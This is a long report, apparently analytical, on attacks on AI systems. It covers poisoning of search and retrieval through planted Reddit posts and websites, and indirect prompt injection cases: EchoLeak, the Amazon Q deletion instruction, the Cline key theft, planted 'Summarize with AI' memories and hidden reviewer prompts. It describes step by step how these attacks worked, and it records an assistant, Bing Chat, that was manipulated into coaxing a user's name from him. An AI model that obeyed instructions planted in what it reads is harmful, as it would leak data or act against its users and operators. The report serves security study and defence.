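| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The study's headline figure of 38–51% counts only the runs in which the page came up. Across all runs, the fake product or business appeared in 22–37% of the reports, which is still a high rate for 13 words of planted text. OmniThink was the least affected because it selects the passages most similar to what it is writing about, which left out some of the planted text.

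Success depended heavily on the topic. When the planted page came up, the agents mentioned a fake roadside-assistance service in 45–100% of cases but a fake cryptocurrency in only 0–30%. The researchers suggest that an unknown cryptocurrency makes the model more sceptical. The agents hardly ever retrieved public pages on weight-loss or muscle-building supplements, so attacks on those topics had almost no chance to work.

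The set-up favoured the attacker in one respect, because a Reddit commenter cannot choose which words the search engine shows in its extract. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore gave the agents whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end, the least favourable position for the attacker. The planted text made up less than 4% of everything the agents retrieved, but the agents still mentioned the fake entity in 30–53% of the runs in which a poisoned thread came up.

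The study was a laboratory demonstration, although it used live search results. The researchers chose example questions and had a language model rephrase them, rather than collecting questions from real users. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* presented the study as a finding about the agents behind tools such as ChatGPT and Google's AI search, but the researchers did not attack either. All three agents they tested wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may be less susceptible. For two commercial products, the researchers only counted cited sources. Public sites supplied 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research, but just 3 of the 748 in OpenAI's Deep Research. If OpenAI's product reads as few Reddit threads as it cites, this attack would seldom reach it.

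A real comment would also have to survive moderation, which the study did not test. Reddit told 404 Media that it had 20 years of experience detecting manipulated content, and that it would ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that they were human. But planted text can last a long time if nobody has a reason to doubt it. Zhang and colleagues mention a Chinese Wikipedia editor whose hundreds of fake articles on Russian history went undiscovered for over a decade.

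The researchers examined several defences:

- Ignoring public sites altogether. This blocks the attack on those sites, but the agent loses people's first-hand experience. The researchers say the reports get worse, yet the average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the scores are not sensitive to this kind of loss.
- Asking another model to check each piece of text. Checking only public sites would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, and checking everything would add 33–61%. The researchers worked out the cost but did not measure how much planted text such a check would catch.
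- Filtering out text with high perplexity, the measure of how hard a text is to predict. The planted text was more predictable than ordinary Reddit comments, so the filter would discard the real people and keep the advertisement.
- Comparing the finished report with a clean one. A poisoned report was more like the clean report on the same question than clean reports on related questions were like one another, so it did not stand out.

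Tingwei Zhang told 404 Media that moderators cannot solve the problem because people genuinely recommend restaurants on Reddit, and a moderator cannot ban a recommendation just because it might mislead a language model.

After a draft of the study became public, moderators of Reddit groups on medical supplements said that people were already trying this in their groups. The researchers then tested 460 questions about supplements and similar substances, many of which US regulators had not approved. Forty-six of one agent's reports (10%) recommended a nonexistent compound. This result estimates the danger but does not show that any real user received such advice.

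### A president's death from rabies

In June 2026 DuckDuckGo's Search Assist showed users a false claim that Donald Trump and his vice president, JD Vance, had died of rabies. The story started as a running joke in r/poisonai, an anti-AI Reddit group, and a site called WKNA49 then published it as news. According to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, WKNA49 wrote that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had advised Trump that a bite from Vance would give him something like superpowers.

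Tom's Guide writes that DuckDuckGo's AI took the claim from Reddit, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report. The joke therefore had to appear on what looked like a news site before the AI repeated it. The public record does not show whether whoever ran WKNA49 was in on the joke or copied it without checking.

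A narrow enough question can create a data void within a very well-covered subject. Few people get more coverage than Trump, but very few pages discuss Trump and rabies. News reports about a living president do not mention that he has not died of rabies, just as recipes do not mention that glue should be left out. This case is therefore consistent with the idea that planted pages succeed mainly on obscure subjects. A model could still have detected the contradiction with every other report from that month if the software had fetched any.

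DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked". It corrected the answer, which does not address the group's other inventions, and planned further updates. Dellinger reports that DuckDuckGo's AI tools run on models from other companies, including Anthropic, Mistral AI and OpenAI. DuckDuckGo can therefore repair the search and the choice of pages more easily than the models.

This counts as an attack in use because the group openly tries to make deployed AI systems repeat falsehoods, and one system did. The harm was small, since anyone could check within seconds whether the president was alive.

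### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a collection of websites that spread pro-Russian disinformation. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, reported that the network seemed intended to influence AI models. The group's researchers call this "LLM grooming", which means mass-producing and duplicating false stories to manipulate what language models write, according to a passage quoted by Mind Matters. The stories could reach an assistant through retrieval or, more slowly, through training data.

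Estimates of how often chatbots repeat the network's claims differ by a factor of about six. In 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found that leading chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. A study later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* put the rate at about 5%. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* reports that the study's researchers found "little evidence to support the grooming theory". The failures were concentrated in data voids, which are topics that reliable sources had written little about.

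The choice of questions could by itself produce a gap this large. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 40% of its answers when almost nobody else has covered the subject, and in 2% of its answers otherwise. If 80% of an audit's questions fall into data voids, the overall rate is

0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × 2% ≈ 32%

If only 8% do, the same chatbot gets

0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 2% ≈ 5%

The failure rate also depends on how answers are scored. An answer can state a false claim as fact, report that a Russian site makes it, or link to the site while rejecting the claim. An audit that counts all three as failures will get a much higher rate than one that counts only the first. Neither the 5% figure nor the one-third figure measures how often ordinary users encounter Russian propaganda, because most of their questions have nothing to do with it.

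An earlier NewsGuard audit gives the sceptics some support. In July 2024, it tested ten leading models on false stories linked to Storm-1516, a different Russian operation that used fake local newspapers such as the "Boston Times". The models repeated the stories 31.75% of the time, according to Lawfare. Writers sometimes conflate this result with the one for the Pravda network. If chatbots did about as badly on both sets of stories, the cause may be a general weakness in judging sources, and the Pravda network's huge output may have added little.

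"Grooming" and data voids differ less in practice than the argument implies. The Harvard study acknowledged that data voids "may be artificially created" and that a disinformation campaign could target them. An operation with many websites can invent a story about an obscure official and publish it on all of them. For a while, the only pages on the subject are its own. Reputable newspapers publish their own coverage only if they think the story is worth denying.

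Later evidence is clearer about Russia's intent than about its success. According to The Cipher Brief, leaked Russian documents known as "Project 2026", which appeared 14 months after the Harvard audit, show that Russia was explicitly targeting AI systems. This weakens the suggestion that the network's presence in chatbots was an accident. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, September 2026) describes research Miller led at Demos, a British think tank, in which a sanctioned Russian influence operation appeared favourably in five leading AI models. Favourable appearance is a different measure from repetition of a specific false claim, so the research cannot show whether the rate of repetition has risen or fallen since 2025.

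In a study cited by Zhang and colleagues, Mochizuki and colleagues examined GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash as they searched the web to answer political questions. Outsiders could easily alter between 7% and 30% of the sources the models cited.

There is therefore good evidence that Russia has tried to influence AI systems, but the effect is still disputed. The lower estimate probably applies better to questions that reputable sources have covered, while the higher one shows what can happen when someone asks about a story that only propagandists have told.

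### Where marketing ends

Companies have long paid for search engine optimisation, the practice of adjusting web pages to rank higher in search results. Zhang and colleagues put that industry at more than $80 billion a year. A newer branch, generative engine optimisation, is meant to get products mentioned in AI answers. Some of its methods are harmless, such as adding statistics and references to a page.

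Others depend on disguise. 404 Media names RedRover, a company that advertises placing brands on Reddit to change AI search results. Moderators of r/biohackers, a group about altering one's own body and health, banned discussion of peptides because sellers' disguised posts had overwhelmed the group. One moderator described a thread in which a supposedly ordinary user asked for advice on cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app. After the thread attracted comments, the user added a link to the app "since people keep asking". The moderator believed the app's makers had written the post and used bots for some of the comments. That is an allegation, and nobody has shown that the thread changed an AI answer.

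*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* argues that there is no obvious boundary between ordinary search optimisation and this kind of manipulation. Ordinary optimisation encourages people to match their text to users' questions, and the same matching makes a false page persuasive to a model. To separate the two, somebody would have to judge whether the text is true.

Technique therefore doesn't reliably separate planted pages from legitimate ones. An airline that publishes its real number as a question and answer uses the same technique as the scammers, but helps its customers. Deception is a better test, whether it is about the facts or about who wrote the page. The fake helpline pages are deceptive in both ways. Germain's ranking was false, although he published it under his own name and later explained it. A seller who poses as a satisfied customer misleads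 people even if the product is good, because readers mistake an advertisement for independent advice.

404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes a website whose articles carry no authors' names. A notice at the foot of every page names the party responsible for distributing the material, which also appears on a public register at the US Department of Justice. Visitors to the site can therefore find out who is behind it, but someone who reads an AI summary may see only the claim and the name of what sounds like a research institute, without the disclosure.

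Search companies could fix that part themselves by showing who published a claim and whether anyone independent supports it. They may face legal pressure to do so. According to 404 Media, a German court has ruled that Google can be liable for what its AI Overviews show, which would make it riskier for the company to treat misleading answers as out of scope.

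## 2023–2026: Assistants that obey instructions hidden in what they read

The fake airline helplines worked only if someone called the number. An attacker who hides instructions rather than false facts in a page or an email may not need the victim to do anything, because many assistants can now send messages, run programs and keep notes for later conversations. In early 2026, an attack of this kind, known as indirect prompt injection, apparently gave an attacker the credentials to release one company's software. Most of the other public cases are tests, failed attempts, or attempts whose effect nobody has measured.

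### One stream of text

A language model reads the operator's instructions (o), the user's request (u) and the fetched material (m) as one sequence, and computes

P(next token | o, u, m)

over and over, adding one token at a time. Nothing in this calculation makes o and u commands and m mere reading matter. Developers can put labels around m and train the model to ignore commands between the labels. That makes the model less likely to obey them, but the labels are text too, and the model can still disregard them.

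Older software had a similar problem, called SQL injection. A website might build a database command by inserting whatever a visitor types into the surname box. If the visitor types a command instead, the database may run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database never treats the surname as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that this solution won't work for language models, because they don't distinguish instructions from data.

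The harm depends on what the assistant is able to do. Suppose an office manager asks hers to summarise the day's emails, and a stranger's email contains a line telling the assistant to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. An assistant that can only write summaries may produce a strange summary. One that can search the mailbox and send messages may forward the invoices. If it also keeps memories, the stranger's line could affect its work for weeks. Roughly,

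expected harm = P(read) × P(obeyed | read) × H

where H is the damage that the assistant's permissions make possible. If a new version obeys strangers half as often but can reach ten times as much of value, the expected harm is five times as high. Better models therefore don't guarantee safer products.

### The first demonstrations

By 2022 people knew that users could override a chatbot operator's instructions by typing their own. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) gave the first full account of how an outsider could do this to someone else's assistant by hiding instructions in what it reads, and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". They listed possible results, including stolen data, fraud, malware, false summaries and assistants that stop working.

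The researchers built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4 that could search, open web addresses, read and send email, look up contacts and store notes. In one test, the assistant read an email with hidden instructions and forwarded them to the user's contacts. If those people had similar assistants, the email could spread without anyone opening it. In another test, the assistant saved part of the attacker's text in its notes. After the researchers reset it, it behaved normally until the user asked about the previous conversation. It then read its notes and came back under the attacker's control, which in this harmless version made it talk like a pirate.

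Those were laboratory demonstrations with prepared emails and pages. The researchers also hid instructions in pages of their own to test Microsoft's Bing Chat, a live product that could read the page a user had open, including text the user could not see. In one session, Bing Chat got a user who said he was a journalist to reveal his name, then urged him to follow a link that would have passed the name to the attacker. The hidden instructions were only to persuade the user without raising suspicion. The model generated the flattery and the "exclusive" invitation it used to do so.

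At that time, Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed a known trick for getting round its rules, but it accepted the same trick from a web page because Microsoft was filtering only what users typed.

A third target, the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, was harder to manipulate. Instructions hidden in a comment changed its suggestions in small examples but had much less effect in larger programs. Greshake and colleagues published sample conversations rather than success rates, so they showed that the attack was possible but not how reliably it worked.

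### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, could read an employee's emails and any file that the employee could open. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could get some of that data out by sending one email. They called the weakness EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study that relies mainly on Aim's own account, describe a sequence that in outline went like this:

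1. The attacker emails an employee. The message looks like ordinary business correspondence, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions lets it through.
2. Some time later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot fetches the attacker's email along with internal documents.
3. The hidden instructions make Copilot put confidential details from those documents into a web address in its answer.
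4. The program that displays the answer loads the address automatically, as it would to show a picture, and the details reach the attacker's server.

Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. The attack still requires the employee to ask Copilot something that leads it to the attacker's message.

Copilot had two other safeguards. One removed outside links from its answers, and the other stopped the display program from loading content from unapproved sites. Aim's researchers bypassed both. Such gaps are ordinary engineering faults. Microsoft closed them on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June.

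Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against a customer, and no victim has come forward. The company has an interest in saying this, and victims would have noticed little because the attacker's email told Copilot not to mention it. But any stolen data would have had to pass through one of Microsoft's own services, so the company was in a good position to look for it.

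Only the researchers who reported the vulnerability extracted anything, in a test on the live product, so Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they write that attackers had "weaponized" prompt injection for the first time. More than 10,000 businesses were using Copilot by mid-2024, which roughly indicates how many were exposed but not how many lost data.

As a more lasting repair, the two authors propose keeping outside emails separate from internal documents when Copilot prepares an answer. Microsoft reportedly added an option to leave them out. Turning it on makes the assistant safer, but the assistant then can't use clients' emails, and reading those is much of what people want it for.

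### A deletion order in Amazon's coding assistant

Many coding assistants run commands on the programmer's computer, which makes their permissions more dangerous than Copilot's were. In July 2025 someone inserted a destructive instruction into Amazon Q, an assistant that works inside a popular code editor.

According to Johnivan (2025), in *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*, a hacker inserted instructions into Amazon's assistant, Amazon Q, on 13 July. *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (AWSInsider, 2025) reports that the instructions were to delete the user's local files and then cloud storage, servers and user accounts, as part of a supposed cleaning job. Amazon shipped the instructions to customers in version 1.84.0.

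*Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, states that a syntax error prevented the added code from running, so it changed nothing on any customer's system. Amazon withdrew the affected version, replaced the access key the hacker had used, and released version 1.85.0. Amazon was lucky if the error was accidental, but the hacker may have made it on purpose. Johnivan reports that the hacker aimed to warn users about poor security, which would fit either explanation.

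Some commentators' estimate that a million developers could have been at risk counts the users of Amazon Q, not the people who installed the faulty version. No one knows how often the model would have carried out such an instruction if it had received one.

The hacker used an access key with excessive permissions to change Amazon Q itself, so his instruction would have reached the model from Amazon's own software rather than from something the assistant had read. This was ordinary hacking that delivered a harmful prompt, much as the infected files on Hugging Face were ordinary malware that arrived with a model.

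In October 2025, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledged a researcher's finding that instructions hidden in a file could make Amazon Q run commands, in some cases without asking the user first. The user had to have a chat open and direct the assistant to the malicious file. This was another test, with no report of an attack.

### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding assistant that had passed five million installations by early 2026. Anyone with an account on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, can post an "issue" there to report a bug or request a feature. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers began using an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude to sort these issues, and they let it execute commands on the machine where it ran.

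The security researcher Adnan Khan soon noticed that a stranger could therefore run commands there too, by putting instructions in the title of an issue. Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that the agent had few permissions but shared temporary storage with the program that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker could leave tampered files in that storage, wait for the nightly program to use them, and steal the keys for publishing new versions of Cline.

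Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January and tried to reach the company several more times over the following weeks, but got no useful reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within about half an hour.

By then someone else had already tried the attack. Khan had tested it on a public copy of Cline's code, where others could see his work. Bargury (2026, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*) recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown person had posted the issue in Cline's real repository on the night of 27 January, with a title copied almost exactly from one of Khan's tests. A few days later the nightly program began to fail in a way that Khan recognised as a sign of tampered storage.

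Cline then tried to replace its publishing keys but deleted the wrong one, so the stolen key still worked. On 10 February an anonymous emailer told Khan that he had valid keys. Khan passed this on to Cline, which assured him that it had revoked all the keys. On 17 February somebody used the stolen key to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) puts the exposure at about eight hours.

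The unauthorised version differed from the genuine one only in also installing OpenClaw, a separate AI agent that the user had not asked for. Cline found no malicious code or theft of user data, and its widely used editor extension was unaffected. Cline does not say how many people installed the unauthorised version.

This is the best-documented real-world attack of its kind. Cline confirmed the weakness, the stolen key and the unauthorised release, but the link between the January issue and the stolen key rests on Bargury's reconstruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* therefore records that the attacker "reportedly" exploited the agent. The dates, the copied title and the failures of the nightly program fit the reconstruction well, and nobody has proposed another way the attacker could have obtained the key.

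The motive is less certain. Bargury thinks the evidence fits a security researcher's demonstration, since the attacker delivered nothing harmful and had targeted another company's test project a day earlier. But researchers who find that a stolen key still works don't normally use it to install software on strangers' computers. Bargury also objected to Cline rating the incident as low severity. Both views have some merit, because the damage was slight but the access would have allowed the attacker to send malware to a great many programmers.

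To fix the problem, Cline removed the agent, stopped using shared storage in programs that handle publishing keys, and switched to a system without long-lived keys. Any future automation of this kind will have read access but won't be able to run commands. These repairs reduced H in the formula above; Cline did not try to lower the chance that a model would follow a stranger's instructions.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

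On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of the company's AI tools helped them get in. The theft is far larger than any other loss in this report, but the tool's role is poorly understood.

Binance published the results of its investigation on 3 November. According to Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, the first breach came in June, when an engineer trying to install an AI coding tool clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of another program. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold customers' money. In September they put a second engineer through a fake job interview and got him to download a "coding assignment" that contained malware.

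Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that the hackers then used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems on 20 October. Nine days later, they ran a malicious script with stolen credentials and began to empty the wallets.

None of these accounts explains how the hackers made the tool work for them. They may have hidden instructions in something it read, which would make this by far the most costly indirect prompt injection on record. But they already controlled the computer of an employee who may have been entitled to use the tool. If he was, they could have typed requests that the tool would have treated as his. They could also have exploited a conventional flaw in the tool's code, or used any access the tool had to colleagues' machines. Only the first explanation involves tampering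 with data that a model reads, so the case does not belong among the confirmed prompt injections.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post) that the victim's AI tool was the only new thing about the attack. The tampered program, fake recruiter, malicious file, reused credentials and excessive permissions were all familiar, he said, and "None of it required a model". He called the attack the first large incident to raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI.

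Segal is right about the familiar steps, and his argument weakens the headline about "vibe coding" (programming by telling an AI what to write). The engineer found the advertisement through his interest in an AI tool, but an advertisement for any other software would have worked too. The question Segal raises was not quite new, however, because an attacker had used Cline's own agent against Cline nine months earlier, on a much smaller scale.

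It would also be wrong to attribute the whole $6.3 billion theft to the AI tool. Hackers who control one engineer's computer can often reach colleagues' machines without AI, and nobody outside the investigation can tell how much time or effort the tool saved these attackers. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist*, reports that Binance rebuilt its systems and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials.

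### Businesses that plant memories

In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that ordinary companies were hiding instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites to try to make assistants favour them.

Such a button opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in. The visible purpose is to summarise the page, but the companies had added an instruction to remember them as a trusted source or recommend them in future conversations. Some had also added whole passages of advertising. An assistant that saved the added text in its memory would treat it as the user's own preference from then on.

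Planting a memory might appeal to a business like that of the plumber with the fake rankings. His pages have to be among the few the assistant reads each time somebody asks about plumbers. After a single click, a planted memory would be there for every later question from that user.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this type from 31 companies. The companies worked in fields including finance, health and law, and one sold security products. Free software for making the buttons was easy to find, and its makers advertised it as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

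This is one of the few counts of hidden instructions outside a laboratory, but Microsoft counted only different wordings, not links, clicks or altered memories, and did not report how many links it had examined. Its conclusion that the practice is "already widespread" therefore goes beyond its figures. But a count based on email misses buttons that appear only on websites, so the true number of companies was probably higher than 31.

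Microsoft also found no user who had received worse advice. Its example of a finance chief who signs a multimillion contract on the advice of a manipulated assistant is invented. The results varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several behaviours that people had reported in its own Copilot. The attacks were aimed at real targets for commercial reasons, but only the attempts are confirmed.

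Unlike in the other cases, the planted request here arrives in the user's own message, because the user's click sent it. Even a model that perfectly separated its user's instructions from outside material would therefore have reason to obey it. Users can protect themselves by checking the saved memories in their assistant's settings and deleting any they don't recognise, though few are likely to do so unless they already suspect a problem.

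### Notes to AI reviewers

Journals and conferences ask researchers to review one another's papers, and some reviewers hand the work to a language model. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 preprints, from 14 institutions in eight countries, with hidden instructions to give a favourable review. The instructions were in white text or tiny letters, like those in the job applicant's doctored CV.

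One author, a professor at Waseda University in Tokyo, defended the practice as a trap for "lazy reviewers" who use AI where a conference forbids it. But an instruction to praise the paper helps the author without exposing those reviewers. An author could expose them by asking the model to include an odd but harmless phrase, then looking for it in the review. A co-author at KAIST, a South Korean university, called the hidden text inappropriate and said he would withdraw the paper.

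Seventeen preprints are very few compared with the many thousands that researchers post every month, and the newspaper did not show that any of the notes had changed a review. The notes are also among the easiest injections to discover once people know to look, because anyone can see them by selecting all the text in the document.

### What defences achieve

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, thinks there is a good chance that developers will never eliminate prompt injection the way they did SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges than it has tricks into acting for them. Programmers can normally fix such a program, but David C believes they can only make a language model harder to confuse, and that some tasks are too risky to give to one.

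Developers have reported large improvements. In 2024 Microsoft researchers tried several ways of marking outside text so that a model could recognise it, and the share of injections that succeeded fell from more than 50% to below 2%. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that test attacks on an assistant that operates a web browser succeeded 23.6% of the time without special safeguards and 11.2% with them. By November, with a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, and better safeguards, the rate was about 1%, which Anthropic said was still a meaningful risk.

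Such figures depend on how hard the attacker tries. In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and against users who try to get forbidden answers. The reported success rate of attacks on most of these defences had been near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

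Results from one product are also a poor guide to another. In Khan's tests on his public copy of Cline's code, the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the same model that had done so well in Anthropic's browser tests, yet it followed the planted instruction in every attempt. The two products handle outside text differently. A browser assistant receives a web page as outside material, which its developers can train the model to distrust. Cline's software pasted the title of each issue into the middle of its own instructions, so the model had little basis for telling them apart. The planted instruction was also to install a helper program, a routine step that a programmer might well have wanted.

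Even a 1% failure rate is a problem if trying again costs nothing. An attacker who sends 500 emails, each with an independent 1% chance of success, gets through at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

A model that ignores one email will probably ignore a near copy, so real attempts are not independent. 500 attempts are also easier to notice than one. David C therefore advises operators to log what their models read and do, and to investigate failed commands, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right. He trusts filters that block known phrases less, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

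His main advice is to use ordinary software to limit what the assistant can do, because no wording can override those limits. One rule he recommends is that a model handling somebody's text should have only that person's privileges. While the office manager's assistant reads a stranger's email, it would be unable to open or send the invoices, because the stranger cannot do either.

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, led by Debenedetti, built a working design based on a similar idea in 2025. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the outside material but cannot take any action. Ordinary code then carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can refuse, for example, to send an invoice to an address taken from a stranger's email. The system completed 77% of a standard set of office tasks with guaranteed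 protection against the attacks it was designed for, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

Separating the plan from the outside material makes the assistant only a little less useful, but the guarantee covers its actions, not the truth of what it writes. A stranger's email could still distort the assistant's summary of it. The separation also would not stop the "Summarize with AI" buttons, because their instructions arrive as part of the user's request. To guard against those, an assistant could show the user each new memory and ask for approval before saving it.

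## How often such attacks happen, and how sophisticated they are

Nobody knows how often attackers tamper with the data that commercial AI systems depend on. A few researchers have tried to find out by asking people in the industry or sorting through public records. Their totals are small, and even smaller after excluding tests, accidents and crimes that did not target an AI system.

### Counts of attacks

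In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 people who worked with machine learning whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but only five of them described an attack on machine learning: three evasion attacks (2.1% of respondents) and two poisoning attacks (1.4%). The other 19 described data breaches, stolen computing power and similar problems, or gave too little detail to classify.

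Some of the five reports are also doubtful. Two of the evasion reports concerned self-driving vehicles that had misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. In the third, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to work out what it rewarded. One of the poisoning reports was vague. In the other, employees of a partner company who feared that automation would replace them stalled or sabotaged their work labelling training data.

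Without the two driving cases, three attacks remain among 139 people, or about 2%. Even if the sample were random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 6%. It was not, because the researchers recruited people through their own contacts and online groups. Only about 50 respondents worked for organisations that had used models in production for at least a year, so many of the others may have had few models that an attacker could reach.

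The survey may also have missed some attacks. In answer to a later question, one respondent described users who tested different comments to learn what the company's spam and abuse models would block, then shared what they learned. This is a real-world evasion attack, but it is not among the five.

In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) analysed what they called 89 real-world attack scenarios. They took 15 from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, 14 from academic papers and 60 from a search of the AI Incident Database for the word "attack". Only 13 of those 60 matched any technique in MITRE's catalogues, and merging similar records reduced those to eight.

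Most of the eight are not attacks on AI systems in use. Two describe the same test, in which Tencent's researchers put stickers on a road. Another is the theft of $50 million from the DAO, a cryptocurrency fund, through a flaw in its ordinary program code. In a fourth, criminals cloned a company director's voice to deceive people rather than a model. The most relevant case is probably the poachers who got past a South African park's high-tech security and killed four rhinos.

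The 14 academic papers describe research, not real-world attacks, and at least one of the ATLAS scenarios was an exercise by Microsoft's own staff. At most 15 of the 89 scenarios (17%) are therefore documented real-world attacks, and the true share is probably much lower because ATLAS includes tests as well as incidents.

ATLAS has since grown to 57 case studies, according to EC-Council, a company that trains security staff. Some of that growth reflects more people looking for cases. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for their help, including banks and security vendors, but do not separate the new incidents from the new exercises. The total therefore doesn't show how often attacks happen or what share of the cases were real attacks.

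### When an attack-resistant model is worth its cost

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) argues that most companies should not pay for a "robust" model, meaning one built to resist such attacks. Training a robust model can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as training an ordinary one. Robust models are also usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, because they have to ignore clues that are useful but easy to fake, like the menu phrases in the toy malware detector.

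Raff and colleagues compare the cost of the two models' errors. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that the resistant model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are hostile. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the resistant model gets hostile inputs wrong only as often as any others. The two models cost the same when

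cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

The left side is the cost of the ordinary model's errors, and the right side is the cost of the resistant model's. Solving for z gives

z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this becomes z = A × p. With 95% accuracy and 1% hostile inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the resistant model must be at least 94.05% accurate.

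Counting errors gives the same answer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are hostile and all of them fool the ordinary model. It also gets 5% of the other 9,900 wrong, or 495, for a total of 595 errors. A resistant model that is 94.05% accurate also makes 595 errors.

The answer changes completely if a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error:

| Hostile share of inputs | Cost of an attack, in ordinary errors | Accuracy the resistant model needs |
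|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 94.05% |
| 1% | 10 | 86.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 47.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 94.06% |

In the third row, the resistant model would be cheaper even if it was wrong more than half the time. No company would want such a model, but the row shows how strongly the comparison depends on the assumption of equal costs. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. For example, a borrower who gets a loan by mistake may repay it, whereas a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad.

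In the last row, attacks are also 100 times rarer, and the answer is almost exactly the same as the first. A company therefore needs a rough estimate of p times cₐ, but few have a good estimate of p. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of the model's decisions by hand. If a company checks 1,000 inputs and finds none hostile, p is probably below 0.3%. But giving up 22 points of accuracy would still be worthwhile if p were 0.3% and attacks were 100 times as costly as ordinary errors. An audit of that size is therefore too small to settle the question for a bank, though it may be enough for a company that sorts holiday photographs.

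Two further points favour the ordinary model. Real resistant models are still fooled sometimes. If half of all attacks got through, the required accuracy in the equal-cost example would rise to about 94.5%. The formula also leaves out the cost of training. Suppose the resistant model gives up half a point of accuracy and costs an extra $100,000 to train, spread over a million inputs. That is 10 cents per input, and with equal costs the model pays for itself only if each error costs more than

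$0.10 / (0.0095 − 0.005) ≈ $22

A misfiled email rarely costs that much, but a wrongly approved loan usually does.

Raff and colleagues also judged how likely each kind of attack was. They rated white-box attacks "impractical" because anyone with that much access usually has an easier option. For example, someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans could alter the patient's record instead. They considered evasion by outsiders "realistic" but poisoning by outsiders "unrealistic", with p close to zero.

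The researchers then reviewed eight supposedly real cases, most of them from ATLAS. Only the Shanghai tax fraud was clearly a real-world attack. Google's 2011 accusation that Microsoft's Bing was copying its search results was disputed. The rest were research, tests on products, or a data leak that nobody is known to have exploited.

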